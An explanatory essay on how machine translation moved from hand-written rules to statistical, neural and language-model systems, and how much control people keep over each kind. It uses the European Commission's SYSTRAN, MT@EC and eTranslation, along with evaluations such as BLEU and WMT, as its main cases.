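# What controllability was lost when machine translation moved from rules to statistics

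## How did translation move from rules to statistics?

Machine translation is the use of computers to translate text from one human language into another. Four kinds of system have followed one another since the 1950s. Rule-based machine translation uses dictionaries and grammar rules that people write by hand. Statistical machine translation chooses the output that scores best under probabilities estimated from translated texts. Neural machine translation uses a neural network trained on translated texts to produce the output one word piece at a time. Large language models are also neural networks, but they are trained on very large amounts of text of all kinds, and translation is one of many tasks they perform on instruction.

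Each change altered where the knowledge of how to translate was held and where a person could step in. A linguist who disliked the output of a rule-based system could open the dictionary entry behind it, but a neural network has no such entry. Controllability here means roughly how far people can foresee a system's failures, correct its errors, trace its results and keep it within a subject field.

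The sentence "I want a green house" can illustrate the differences between rule-based and statistical translation. Petrits (2001) used it in *EC SYSTRAN* to explain the European Commission's rule-based system, a version of the commercial program SYSTRAN.

### Dictionaries and grammar

Peter Toma, a Hungarian-born American, invented SYSTRAN in the late 1950s, and the US Air Force installed its first operational language pair, Russian to English, in 1969. The Commission's version worked in stages, each passing its result to the next.

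The program first looks up each English word in a dictionary of single words and checks a second dictionary for fixed expressions. The entries carry grammatical and semantic codes as well as translations. In the analysis stage, the program works out the structure of the English sentence before producing any French. This is difficult because "want" and "house" can each be a noun or a verb, and "green" can be an adjective or a noun. The program goes from left to right to settle each word's part of speech, then marks the clauses, links "green" to "house" and "house" to "want", and identifies "I" as the subject. It stores all this in up to 180 bytes attached to each word.

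Transfer looks up the French equivalents in their dictionary forms, which gives *je vouloir vert maison*. Synthesis then conjugates *vouloir*, adds the article, makes the adjective agree with the feminine noun and moves it after the noun, which gives *je veux une maison verte*.

People wrote the dictionaries and programs that hold such a system's knowledge. In December 2000 the Commission's single-word dictionary held about 1.08 million meanings across 18 language pairs, and the expressions dictionary another 540,000. Staff could change any of them. If the default French for the verb "work" was *fonctionner*, which suits machines, a coder could add a rule that gives *travailler* whenever the subject is human. Coders could also overrule the program's analysis of particular words. Petrits gives the example of a program that treats the word after "go to" as a verb, which is right for "go to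 help" but wrong for "go to school". One dictionary rule makes "school" a noun in that position. The Commission normally updated the dictionaries every month, but could do it within 24 hours if necessary.

### Phrase pairs and probabilities

The American mathematician Warren Weaver suggested a statistical approach in 1949, but the idea made little progress until a group at IBM returned to it in the late 1980s. *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (Brown et al., 1990) described a system with no hand-written grammar. The system treated translation as a search for the most probable sentence in the target language given the source sentence.

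Write *f* for the sentence given and *e* for the sentence sought. (The letters come from French and English, the languages of the early experiments. In the example here *f* is the English sentence and *e* the French one.) Bayes' theorem states that P(e|f) equals P(e) × P(f|e) / P(f). Since P(f) is the same for every candidate, it drops out, and the system has to choose

ê = the *e* that maximises P(e) × P(f|e).

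This is the noisy-channel formula. The name comes from information theory, where an engineer recovers a message from a distorted signal. Here the source sentence is treated as the distorted signal and the translation as the original message. The first factor, the language model, measures fluency, or how likely *e* is as a sentence of the target language. Developers estimate it by counting short word sequences in large amounts of target-language text, translated or not. The second factor, the translation model, measures fidelity, or how well *e* accounts for *f*. Developers estimate it from texts that exist in both languages.

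IBM's early models translated word by word, while the phrase-based systems of the 2000s used longer sequences. A program first aligns the words of each sentence with the words of its translation, then collects every pair of word sequences that match under this alignment, such as "green house" and *maison verte*. These sequences need not be grammatical phrases. The probability of a pair is the number of times the French sequence occurs with this English counterpart, divided by the number of times it occurs at all. To translate, the system splits the source sentence into sequences it has collected, replaces each with a translation, tries different orders and keeps the combination with the best total score.

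Some invented numbers illustrate the choice. The scores are base-10 logarithms of probabilities, so adding scores is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, and the system selects the highest sum (the one nearest zero).

| Candidate | Language model | Translation model | Sum | Sum with the language model counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *je veux une maison verte* | −9 | −2 | −11 | −20 |
| *je veux une verte maison* | −12 | −2 | −14 | −26 |
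| *je veux une serre* | −8.4 | −3 | −11.4 | −19.8 |

The second candidate has the right words in the wrong order, so the language model gives it a low probability without using any rule about French adjectives. The third means "I want a greenhouse". It gets some probability because writers sometimes type "green house" when they mean the glass building, but it loses by a small margin.

The last column belongs to the successor of the noisy-channel formula, the log-linear model, which became standard in phrase-based systems. It chooses

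ê = the *e* that maximises λ₁h₁(e,f) + λ₂h₂(e,f) + … + λₙhₙ(e,f).

Each *h* is a feature, which scores some aspect of the candidate, and each λ is the weight of that feature. With two features, log P(e) and log P(f|e), and both weights set to 1, the formula is the same as the noisy-channel formula. Developers added more features, such as the translation probability in the other direction, a penalty for reordering, and a count of the words produced. They then used a program to tune the weights until the output came as close as possible to a set of reference translations.

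A statistical system stores its knowledge in two very long, machine-compiled tables, one of phrase pairs and one of word sequences. People can still add or delete phrase pairs, choose other training texts, or adjust a weight. But adding *maison verte* to the table does not guarantee that the system will choose it over the alternatives, whereas a dictionary rule applies whenever its conditions hold and no other rule overrides it. Adjusting a weight is even less precise, because it affects every sentence the system translates. In the example, doubling the language model's weight changes the translation from one meaning "green house" to one meaning "greenhouse", and the same doubling applies to all other sentences.

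### Networks and instructions

Around 2016 the large public services, Google's and Microsoft's among them, began to switch to neural machine translation. A neural system also works with probabilities, but it has no phrase table and no separate language model. One network estimates the whole of P(e|f) directly, as a product of small steps:

P(e|f) = P(e₁|f) × P(e₂|e₁,f) × P(e₃|e₁,e₂,f) × …

At each step the network takes the English sentence and the French produced so far, and assigns a probability to every word piece in its vocabulary. The most probable first word is *Je*, followed by *veux* and *une* at the next two steps. At the fourth, the probability is split mainly between *maison* and *serre*. The choice affects what follows, since *verte* is likely to come after *maison*, while the sentence is likely to end after *serre*. A search procedure usually extends a few of the most probable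 partial translations in parallel before selecting one.

The network stores what it has learned in millions of numerical weights, which training adjusts together. No translator can point to the ones that turn "house" into *maison*, because the same weights help translate everything else. Developers therefore have to intervene more indirectly, by changing the training texts, training the finished network further on texts of their choice, or restricting which word pieces the search may choose.

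A large language model produces text by the same kind of step, but the preceding text also includes an instruction. A user can ask for a French translation and add that the house is green and not made of glass. This is the most direct way to control a translation since the dictionary entry, and it needs no coding manual. The instruction usually shifts the probabilities of the next word pieces in the direction the user wants, but nothing in the mechanism guarantees that the model will follow it.

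### One institution, three systems

The European Commission, the executive of the European Union, best illustrates these changes because it used three generations of machine translation in turn on much the same kind of official text. It signed a contract with Toma's company in December 1975 and started a pilot from English into French in 1976. Its version of SYSTRAN was later called ECMT, for European Commission Machine Translation. Pilos (2011), in *Machine Translation at the European Commission*, counted 28 language pairs in ten languages at the end, though from 2006 the Commission did only linguistic maintenance, and only on a couple of pairs.

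The European Commission's rule-based translation service, ECMT, ran until December 2010, although its development ended in 1998 (Pilos). A timeline that the Commission published in 2026 incorrectly lists rule-based translation as "in use from 1976 to 1998". Foti (2020), in *eTranslation*, counted 2.5 million pages through ECMT in 2009.

ECMT stopped because of a lawsuit over who was allowed to edit its rules. The Commission had ended its collaboration agreement with the SYSTRAN company in 1991, then worked with a subsidiary from 1997 to 2002 to move the system from a mainframe to Unix. In October 2003 it invited tenders for further work, and it awarded two of the ten lots to another firm, Gosselies. According to the General Court of the European Union's press release *The General Court orders the Commission to pay Systran liquidated damages* (2010), the work included "enhancements, adaptations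 and additions to linguistic routines" and improvements to the analysis, transfer and synthesis programs. Rule-based systems allow this kind of correction by hand. SYSTRAN objected that the work would alter code it owned, and sued in 2007.

On 16 December 2010 the General Court, the EU's court of first instance for such claims, found that the Commission had infringed SYSTRAN's copyright and know-how. It awarded the company €12,001,000: €7 million for what a licence would have cost, €5 million for the effect on its business, and €1,000 for non-material damage. The Commission had relied in part on its rights in the dictionaries its own staff had encoded, but it could not establish which parts of the core program and the linguistic routines those rights covered.

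SYSTRAN had asked for an immediate halt to the infringement, but the General Court granted only damages, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *European Commission v Systran SA* (2013). The General Court warned, however, that the company could sue again over any damage after the judgment. The Commission suspended ECMT in the same month as the judgment. In *Language tools and technologies at the European Commission*, Martikonis (2011), then acting head of the Commission's translation department, gave the ruling as the reason.

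On 18 April 2013 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled the ruling for lack of jurisdiction. It held that whether the Commission could give the work to a third party depended on a series of contracts going back to 1975, and that disputes over those contracts belonged before national courts. It dismissed SYSTRAN's claim without deciding whether there had been any infringement, and SYSTRAN's *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment in Case C-103/11P* (2013) confirmed that the company had to pay the Commission's costs in both courts. By then ECMT had been out of service for more than two years.

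The court case determined when the Commission's rule-based service stopped, but the decision to build a new system came earlier and had several motives. An internal task force confirmed the need for a new system in May 2010, seven months before the ruling. Management approved a plan in June, and work began in September. Pilos reports that the task force considered data-driven systems "a major technological breakthrough" and also wanted confidentiality, continuity and technological independence. Accuracy was at most one of these motives. Pilos was still planning to compare the new engines with the alternatives in late 2011 and 2012, when ECMT was already gone.

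The successor, MT@EC, was a statistical system. It used Moses, an open-source toolkit for phrase-based translation, and took its data from Euramis, the archive in which the EU institutions have stored their translations since 1995. According to Tyers (2013), one team exported the archive as plain text, a second trained the models on it, and a third built the interfaces. Foti (2012), in *MT@EC*, listed the expertise of the Commission's 1,750 translators as a further ingredient. Some staff had access to trial engines from March 2011, and the full service opened on 26 June 2013, ten weeks after the annulment.

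Martikonis had promised that the Commission would have "full control of the system", meaning ownership and confidentiality. The Commission did gain this kind of control, and its engineers could now alter any part of the system without a licence from SYSTRAN. However, the system was no longer a set of rules in which a linguist could find a mistake and correct it.

The neural system eTranslation replaced MT@EC on 15 November 2017, according to the European Commission's page about the service, and in May 2026 the Commission still described it as neural machine translation. Language models came first in tools that draft briefings and replies, in 2024. The European Commission's *Translating for Europe* (2025) then listed an "LLM-based enhancement feature" within eTranslation itself. In July 2026 the translation department released its own language model, which is already used in the Commission's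 summarising tool, according to Slator (2026), a news site for the translation industry. The engineers started from an open model by the French company Mistral AI and continued its training on Euramis, the archive already used to build a phrase table and a set of neural translation engines. They chose this over fine-tuning, a lighter form of further training, because they wanted to update the whole model and because fine-tuning, as the European Commission puts it, "would narrow its scope".

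### Four properties and two transitions

Controllability concerns what the Commission's translators could do about a wrong sentence, which is different from "control" in the Commission's sense of ownership. Controllability has four parts.

- A predictable failure is an error that a user who knows the system can foresee from the input, or at least recognise in the output.
- A correctable error is one that people can remove on purpose, soon, and without causing many new ones.
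- Auditability is the possibility of tracing an output to the rule, data or computation that produced it.
- A domain constraint is a limit that holds a system to a subject field, either by refusing other text, as Canada's weather-bulletin system METEO did, or by prescribing the field's terms and style.

A system can have one of these without the others. The Commission's rule-based system, for example, remained auditable while correcting it became slow and difficult. English has more than 80 types of homograph, words that can be more than one part of speech, and some of the routines for telling them apart grew to several thousand lines. Anyone with the expertise could read them and find the faulty line. Yet Petrits reports that the program became difficult to manage and that progress slowed from year to year, until the developers reorganised the work into two passes and moved the real exceptions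 into the dictionary.

Domain constraints could also cause errors. The French word *coeur* means "heart", but in a text about nuclear energy it usually means the core of a reactor. If a user of the Commission's system set the subject field to "energy", the program would translate *coeur* as "core" every time, even in a sentence about somebody's heart. A user who knew the setting could predict this error. With a large language model, a plain instruction may well correct the translation, but nobody can explain in detail the computation that produced the correction.

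Machine translation moved away from rules in two transitions, first to phrase-based systems and then to neural networks, and it matters which one a loss belongs to. Both kinds of system learn from translated texts, so both are statistical in a loose sense. When phrase-based systems replaced rules, the explanation for a translation became a sum of scores instead of a reason written by a person. Developers could still have the system report which phrase pair had produced which French words, and could look for the training sentences that contained the pair. The search also tracked the source sentence and normally had to use each of its words exactly once. A phrase pair might translate a word badly or leave it out, but developers could find the omission in the phrase table.

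Neural machine translation removed both the phrase table and the record of which source words had been translated. An ordinary neural system has no mechanism to ensure that it translates every source word, so it can drop half a sentence and still read well, or produce a hallucination, which is fluent output that the source text does not support. The European Commission moved from rules to statistics between December 2010 and June 2013, and from statistics to neural translation in November 2017. A kind of error that its translators met only after 2017 is therefore hard to blame on the loss of the rules.

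## What did the change bring in quality, coverage and cost?

The main advantage of the early statistical systems over rule-based ones was that engineers could build them quickly for any pair of languages with enough translated text. The statistical systems were not clearly more accurate at first. The large gains in accuracy came later, with neural networks and then large language models.

### Early comparisons

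In the early 1990s ARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded IBM's statistical system Candide and tested it against SYSTRAN on French newspaper articles. Judges scored the English output for fluency and for adequacy, meaning how much of the original content it conveyed. *The Candide System for Machine Translation* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 1994) reports that, on a scale from 0 to 1, Candide scored slightly higher than SYSTRAN on fluency in 1993 (0.58 to 0.54) but lower on adequacy (0.67 to 0.74). This result fits Candide's design, which had a separate language model for fluency.

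Ten years later, a rule-based system still beat a statistical one in a small test. Thurmair (2004), in *Comparing Rule-based and Statistical MT Output*, used German texts about R/3, business software from SAP. A leading statistical group in Aachen trained a system on about a million words of these texts. The rule-based system was Personal Translator, a commercial product. Thurmair worked for the company that made it, which is a reason for caution, but the statistical system had the advantage of training on the same kind of text as the test. Personal Translator got only 20 new dictionary entries, which took less than ten minutes to add.

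The test consisted of 68 sentences, each 14 words or punctuation marks long and free of words unknown to the statistical system.

| English output | Statistical | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical, and conveys the content | 16 (24%) | 30 (44%) |
| Ungrammatical but understandable | 31 (46%) | 24 (35%) |
| Not understandable without the German | 21 (31%) | 14 (21%) |

With so few sentences, the difference in the last row could be chance. The difference in the first row probably is not.

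The rule-based system translated one German sentence as "The second partial tree describes the structure of the data stock to be read", which is clumsy but correct. The statistical system's translation began "to read data with data with data with the second". Thurmair attributed about 55% of the statistical system's worst sentences to systematic grammatical problems, such as German verbs that come at the end of a clause, and doubted that more training text would solve them. In two thirds of the rule-based system's worst sentences, the program had picked the wrong translation from several in its dictionary. The statistical system was better at choosing translations, and at prepositions, because its training text contained only the translations that SAP used.

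Thurmair considered wrong word choices less of a problem than users' inability to correct them. Users of the statistical system could not add a word or select a preferred translation.

### The dispute over BLEU

Human judges are slow and expensive, and developers of statistical systems wanted to test every small change. From 2002 most of them relied on BLEU, an automatic score that measures how far an output overlaps with one or more human translations of the same text, called references. The formula is

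BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

Here p₁ is the share of the output's words that also occur in a reference, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the corresponding shares for sequences of two, three and four words. BP, the brevity penalty, lowers the score when the output is shorter than the reference and is 1 otherwise.

Suppose the reference is *je voudrais une maison verte* ("I would like a green house"). The output *je veux une maison verte* ("I want a green house") is an acceptable translation, but it matches only 4 of 5 words, 2 of 4 pairs, 1 of 3 triples and neither of the two four-word sequences, so it scores 0. The output *je voudrais une maison rouge*, which asks for a red house, matches 4 of 5 words, 3 of 4 pairs, 2 of 3 triples and 1 of 2 four-word sequences, and scores about 0.67. Developers add up the matches over a whole test set, so zeros are rare, but outputs that share the reference's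 wording still score higher. Thurmair objected to this kind of measurement, arguing that three translators will produce four versions and call all of them correct, so no translation is canonical.

The objection mattered because the most prominent results of the period were BLEU scores. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran regular public evaluations in which research groups and companies translated the same unseen news texts. In 2005 Google's statistical system scored 0.51 for Arabic into English, while SYSTRAN scored 0.11. For Chinese into English, the scores were 0.35 and 0.15.

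*Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) compared BLEU scores with human judgements of French-to-English translations by SYSTRAN and by statistical systems trained on the proceedings of the European Parliament. BLEU placed SYSTRAN far below where the human judges placed it. One likely reason is that statistical systems learn from texts like the reference translations, so they tend to use the same words. Another is that their developers tuned the feature weights to raise the BLEU score, which nobody did for a rule-based system.

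This kind of bias probably does not explain the whole gap in the NIST results, especially for Arabic. But the figures do not measure how much better the statistical translations were for a reader, and they do not mean that Google's translations were almost five times as good.

### How much rules had improved

The case for abandoning rules also depended on how fast rule-based systems were still improving. Hutchins (2003), in *Has machine translation improved?*, searched an archive for unedited output from old systems, then ran the same source texts through the translation products and free websites of 2003.

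The earliest comparison showed obvious progress. In 1959 an IBM system at the US Air Force produced an almost unreadable translation of a Russian text, with phrases such as "scientific-ateistichesky propaganda". SYSTRAN's 2003 translation was poor, but a reader could get the gist.

Translation from Russian improved much less after the 1970s. In 1976 SYSTRAN translated a helicopter's vertical landing as a "vertical fitting". In 2003 it gave "fitting/landing", leaving the reader to choose, and the word order of another clause had become worse. Hutchins judged the newer version only marginally better.

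Translation from French had done better. In 1983 the Commission's SYSTRAN translated *elle*, which referred to a reduction in working hours, as "she". By 2003 the public versions gave "it", although they still used "which" for a person. The comparison covers only a handful of texts, because few originals survive with their raw translations, and Hutchins called the conclusions tentative. They agree with Petrits's account, in which the Commission's system improved less each year. Rule-based translation was still improving, but only slowly for well-developed language pairs.

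### Languages, pages and money

The gain in coverage is much easier to establish. The Commission's 28 rule-based language pairs took more than two decades to develop. Ten languages allow 90 pairs, counting each direction separately, so the system covered less than a third of the combinations even among its own languages. Its statistical successor covered all the EU's official languages, of which there are now 24, with 552 possible directions. (Text can pass through English, so a separate engine for each is unnecessary.)

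For each new language pair, coders had to write the rule-based dictionaries by hand, whereas the statistical and neural systems could learn from the translations already in Euramis. According to Foti, staff prepared the neural engines by copying the archive, removing about 10% of it as faulty or duplicate, and training each engine for weeks.

These engines were cheap partly because the EU had already paid its translators to produce the training data. In 2004, Thurmair disputed the claim that rules cost too much, arguing that no translated texts existed for nearly half of all practical cases and that a statistical system needed new training for every subject field. Developers could set up a specialised rule-based system in a few months. Nobody could compare the prices of general-purpose systems, because no general-purpose statistical system existed yet.

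People still write rules for languages with little translated text. *Precision over Scale* (2026) describes a rule-based translator from Polish into Silesian, a regional language of southern Poland. The translator has 31,757 word pairs and 2,349 grammar rules, which its developers drew from dictionaries and studies of Silesian, some more than a century old. Machine Translate's *WMT26*, the programme of this year's main machine translation conference, also lists a system for Northern Sámi and English built from existing dictionaries and rules.

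The Commission's page counts show how much more machine translation people now use.

| Year | System | Pages translated |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | ECMT (rule-based) | 2.5 million |
| 2017 | MT@EC (statistical) | 18 million |
| 2018 | eTranslation (neural) | 41 million |
| 2019 | eTranslation | 95 million |
| 2025 | eTranslation, with a language-model feature | 890 million |

The figures up to 2019 come from Foti and the last from the European Commission. They measure demand and access as well as quality. More people could use the later systems; eTranslation is free for public administrations, small businesses and civil society organisations across the EU and in some other countries. The court case ended the rule-based service in 2010, so nobody knows how much traffic it would have had in 2017.

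In 2025, eTranslation produced more than three times as many pages as the roughly 270 million held in Euramis. To check them all in a year, a staff of 1,750 translators, the Commission's number in 2012, would have to read about half a million pages each. Most readers must therefore be relying on text whose errors no translator has corrected.

### Accuracy in neural systems and language models

The switch from statistical to neural systems greatly improved translation quality. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) asked people to compare the neural system's output with that of Google's phrase-based service. The neural system made 60% fewer errors on average on isolated, simple sentences.

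For language models the best evidence comes from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, where organisers give many systems the same new texts. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, collected translations from 60 systems and had people rate the best of them in 16 language pairs. The texts included news, social media posts, fiction and transcribed speech, and the organisers chose difficult ones where they could. In most pairs the raters marked each error and then gave every passage a score from 0 to 100.

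Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group in 14 of the 16 pairs, and in 10 of those it equalled or beat the professional human translation. The table gives the scores for the six pairs in which people also rated ONLINE-B, the organisers' anonymous label for a public translation service. People rated NLLB, a neural network Meta built only for translation, in three of the six.

| English into | Human | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | ONLINE-B | NLLB |
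|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 72.2 | 60.2 | – |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 68.0 | 51.8 | 24.1 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 83.7 | 78.0 | – |
| Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | 92.5 | 90.6 | 53.5 |
| Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 82.8 | 67.2 | 75.6 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 60.6 | 77.0 | 1.7 | – |

The general language models beat both the public service, ONLINE-B, and the dedicated translation network, NLLB, every time. These results do not isolate the effect of the method, because NLLB is an older and much smaller model and the technology behind ONLINE-B is not public. The Arabic score was very low because many systems produced Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the Egyptian variety.

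Nearly all the teams that entered had moved to language models. Even SYSTRAN submitted an adapted version of EuroLLM, an open European model, and scored 75.6 in Japanese, slightly below ONLINE-B.

Language models still failed in languages with little text. In Maasai, which people speak in Kenya and Tanzania, the best system scored 9.8 out of 100. The human translation scored only 9.6 and the raters agreed poorly with one another, so the scores are weak evidence for the ranking. But the organisers considered the machine translations largely unusable, and some were in Swahili instead of Maasai.

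Translating the main test set in all language pairs cost Kocmi and colleagues $251 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, much of it for reasoning the model generated before answering. The same work cost $32 with GPT-4.1 and under $7 with DeepSeek-V3, an open model that ranked close behind the other two in several pairs.

The old problem with BLEU has also returned with newer automatic scores. At WMT25, automatic scoring ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first in all but one language pair. Human raters often placed it much lower, and in Egyptian Arabic they gave it 3.2 out of 100. Its developers had used automatic quality scores as the reward in training, much as earlier developers had tuned phrase-based systems to BLEU.

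*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports a related fault that the team found while preparing for WMT26. They had seven models translate 3,277 documents and used automatic scores to pick the best version of each. About 145 of the selected translations were in the wrong language. Of 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian, because the scores rewarded fluent text regardless of its language. A separate language check solved the problem. In the human evaluation that followed, their translations were level with the strongest entries when they had picked the output of a leading commercial model, and up to 17 points lower otherwise.

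An automatic ranking of the 2026 entries supports the same conclusion. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), a language model ranked GPT-5.5 and two specialised systems near the top and small open models near the bottom. It also ranked machine translations that people had corrected above translations that people had written from scratch. Given the record of automatic scores, this is weaker evidence than the human ratings.

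The tests use different languages, texts and scales, so their results cannot be combined into one figure for the gain in accuracy. They suggest that the Commission mainly gained more languages for less work when it gave up editable rules for statistics, and that the large improvement in accuracy came after 2016, when developers also gave up the phrase table. Any improvement in accuracy from the first change probably varied by language pair.

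## Could users predict where a system would fail?

Neural systems and language models make far fewer errors than the systems they replaced, but users find it harder to predict which sentences will go wrong. Errors in rule-based output often followed from something visible in the source text, such as a misspelling or a surname that is also an ordinary word. Statistical systems added errors caused by training texts that users never saw. Neural systems added errors that read fluently, which a reader can miss even when reading the translation.

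### Visible errors at the Commission

When a word was missing from its dictionary, the European Commission's SYSTRAN left it in the source language. Wheeler (1984), in *Changes and improvements to the European Commission's Systran MT system 1976/84*, recalls early translations in which a typical sentence had more unknown words than known ones. These translations were hard to read, but post-editors (translators who correct machine output) could see exactly which words the dictionary lacked.

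The system also translated surnames as if they were ordinary words. Mr Duck, head of translation at the Council of Ministers, became "M. Canard" in French. Renée Van Hoof, who ran the interpreting service, became "Madame Sabot de Camionnette", from the French words for "hoof" and "delivery van". Until the developers had a working routine for recognising names, anyone who knew the system could expect this error with a surname that was also a common noun.

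Staff could predict some errors only after working out what caused them. French scientific texts sometimes cited English papers, and the program translated their titles as if they were French. It turned "Four simple but efficacious methods for osmosis of blood or water" into "Simple furnace drank efficacious methods tribunal osmosis of gold blood toilet", because in French *four* means "furnace", *but* can mean "drank" and *or* means "gold". Translators puzzled over sentences like this several times a week. The developers then added a counter that left a sentence untranslated if more than half its words were unknown, a crude version of the refusals built into Canada's METEO.

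Other improvements made failures harder to see. One routine converted the endings of unknown words, so that *radiologue* became "radiologist" without a dictionary entry. Wheeler remarks that the post-editor "wouldn't even notice the trick". But it could also turn *pirogue*, a canoe, into a "pirogist" and mark it as a human profession. When the routine converted a word instead of leaving it in French, post-editors lost a visible sign that the dictionary had a gap.

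By 2001 the Commission was teaching new officials how to write for the system. *The Commission's MT System* (Petrits, Braun-Chen and colleagues, 2001) gives examples of what went wrong and how to avoid it.

| Source text | Result | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| "The Commission vice president", without a hyphen | *Le président du vice de la Commission* ("the president of vice") | Check the spelling first |
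| "Bush blocked Parliament proposal" | *Le buisson a bloqué la proposition du Parlement* ("the shrub blocked …") | Avoid clipped sentences; "Mr Bush" comes out correctly |
| A line break in the middle of a sentence | The program analyses the two halves as separate sentences | Keep the format simple |

This advice was useful because the author could remove the cause of each error before sending the text. The Commission also told users that the translation quality of a whole document depended on the type of text, how well it was written, how long developers had worked on the language pair and how closely the two languages were related. An official could therefore expect a better result from meeting minutes translated from French into Spanish than from a literary text translated into German.

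A user's knowledge of where a system fails lasts only as long as the system stays the same. In spring 1981 the Commission gave translators a fixed version and moved the developers' experiments to a separate one, because output had been changing from week to week.

### When rules interacted

Even the developers could not foresee every error. In one French text, SYSTRAN translated the name of its inventor, Dr. Peter Toma, as "Dr. separated into various volumes", because *toma* is a past form of the obscure French verb *tomer*, to divide into volumes. According to Wheeler, the staff took quite some time to work out who the doctor was.

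In another case, a coder could not understand why the system had produced a sentence about an aircraft changing its "bowl of flight". The dictionary contained the correct translation of *assiette de vol*, "flight attitude", which is the angle at which an aircraft flies. But a colleague had added a rule that translated *assiette* as "bowl" whenever the verb *manger*, "to eat", appeared in the sentence, and here the pilot was eating lunch. The entry and the rule were each reasonable on their own. By 1984 each language pair had about 70,000 single-word entries and 35,000 expressions, too many for anyone to check every combination in advance.

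Users could predict the frequent, simple failures of a rule-based system better than the rare ones caused by a combination of rules. The rare failures were still easy to recognise, because readers would not mistake a phrase like "bowl of flight" for a technical term.

### Writing in a controlled language

A controlled language is an ordinary language with a restricted vocabulary and grammar. Companies use controlled languages to make manuals easier to read or translate. Controlled languages go further than the Commission's drafting advice because software can check every sentence before translation.

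The best-documented case is Caterpillar, the American maker of heavy machinery. It wrote more than 100,000 new pages of documentation a year and wanted them translated into up to 35 languages. It chose KANT, a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University that converted each English sentence into a language-neutral representation of its meaning and generated translations from that representation.

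*Controlled English for Knowledge-Based MT* (Mitamura and Nyberg, 1995) describes the rules for writers. The vocabulary had about 60,000 words and phrases, each with a single meaning where possible. Writers had to replace "turn on" with "start", because "on" can also be a preposition. "When starting the engine" became "When you start the engine", which names the person who acts. "Extend and retract the cylinders" became "Extend the cylinders and retract the cylinders".

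A checking program then looked for words outside the vocabulary, tried to analyse each sentence with the grammar, and prompted the author to choose if it found more than one analysis. The heading "Clean Filters", for instance, could be an instruction or a description of some filters. The program stored the author's choice in the text as a tag for the translation system.

The checker used the same analysis program as the translation system. Hayes, Maxwell and Schmandt (1996) point out in *Controlled English Advantages for Translated and Original English Documents* that the translation system could therefore analyse any sentence that passed. A sentence that did not pass would probably be translated wrongly or not at all, so authors knew before translation which sentences were likely to fail.

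Mitamura and Nyberg tested about 750 sentences. With a general vocabulary and grammar, the program found an average of 27.0 analyses per sentence. With a restricted vocabulary and grammar, and the author's choices, it found 1.04, and 95.6% of the sentences received a single representation of their meaning. These figures measure ambiguity, which is only one source of bad translations. The first language pair, English to French, had reached 90% accuracy on controlled texts, and the developers were still tuning it.

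A sentence could also pass with the wrong meaning. The controlled grammar allowed adverbs to modify only verbs. When an author wrote "Do not stand directly under a hoist", the program linked "directly" to "stand" instead of "under". It found only one analysis, so it did not prompt the author to clarify, and the error went into the translation of a safety warning. Mitamura and Nyberg were considering asking authors to confirm the analysis of some constructions known to cause trouble.

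This predictability was expensive. Hayes and colleagues, whose company built the checker, acknowledge that it made the authors significantly less productive, although Caterpillar found the loss acceptable. Caterpillar had about 150 authors working in one building with identical software, and it translated enough pages to recover the cost. None of the other companies that Hayes and colleagues approached came close to that volume, and their authors worked in different places. Hayes and colleagues designed a looser controlled English for one of these companies, Diebold, and left the translation to people.

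The guarantee also depended on the checker and the translation system sharing a grammar. A statistical or neural system has no grammar that a checker could use to certify a sentence, though writing simple, unambiguous sentences may well still help.

### Errors from the training data

In January 2016 Google Translate began translating the Ukrainian for "Russian Federation" into Russian as "Mordor", the evil realm in *The Lord of the Rings*. It translated the surname of Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, as "sad little horse". Ukrainian media also reported that "Russians" became "occupiers", but according to RFE/RL's *Google Translate Makes Russia 'Mordor,' Lavrov 'Sad Little Horse'*, a test on 5 January did not reproduce this. The errors stayed online for at least most of a day.

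Google still used phrase-based translation at the time. According to Meduza's *Spokesperson explains why Google Translate thought Russia is Tolkien’s land of evil* (2016), Google's press office explained that the service relied on patterns in hundreds of millions of documents. Lorenzetti's *Google Translate Mistakes Russia for J.R.R. Tolkein’s ‘Mordor’* (2016) says the terms probably came from how some Ukrainians wrote about Russia after the annexation of Crimea. The Independent's *Google says Russian translation error that referred to politician* suggests that protesters caused them to be inserted. None of these accounts identifies the texts responsible.

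If the first explanation is right, the system gave "Mordor" a high probability as a translation of the Ukrainian for "Russian Federation" because enough translated texts used it that way, whatever the writers' reasons.

A careful user might have anticipated trouble with "M. Canard", because "canard" is also the common noun for "duck". The Ukrainian input contained no such warning sign. "Russian Federation" is the correctly spelled official name of a country, so no drafting advice could have helped. The service had also made political errors in the other direction. In mid-2015 it had translated "Revolution of Dignity", a Ukrainian name for the 2014 uprising, as "political crisis in Ukraine".

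Some of these errors were also easier for a reader to recognise than others. "Mordor" was obvious enough to make the news. But "occupiers" or "political crisis" produced a fluent sentence with a plausible political slant, which a Russian speaker might attribute to the Ukrainian author.

### One test for three kinds of system

A test suite is a set of sentences chosen to test particular problems, such as idioms or verb forms. It can show whether a type of system has characteristic weaknesses that a user could learn. *A Linguistic Evaluation of Rule-Based, Phrase-Based, and Neural MT Engines* (Burchardt, Macketanz and colleagues, 2017) used one to compare seven systems, including Lucy, a commercial rule-based product, and Google's service before and after it switched to neural translation in 2016. When an output differed from a corrected translation, a linguist judged how it handled the problem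 under test and ignored any other mistakes.

The table gives the share of correct results from German into English.

| Problem | Sentences | Lucy (rule-based) | Google, phrase-based | Google, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb tense, aspect and mood | 529 | 91% | 59% | 80% |
| Questions and words that belong together but stand far apart | 66 | 62% | 12% | 79% |
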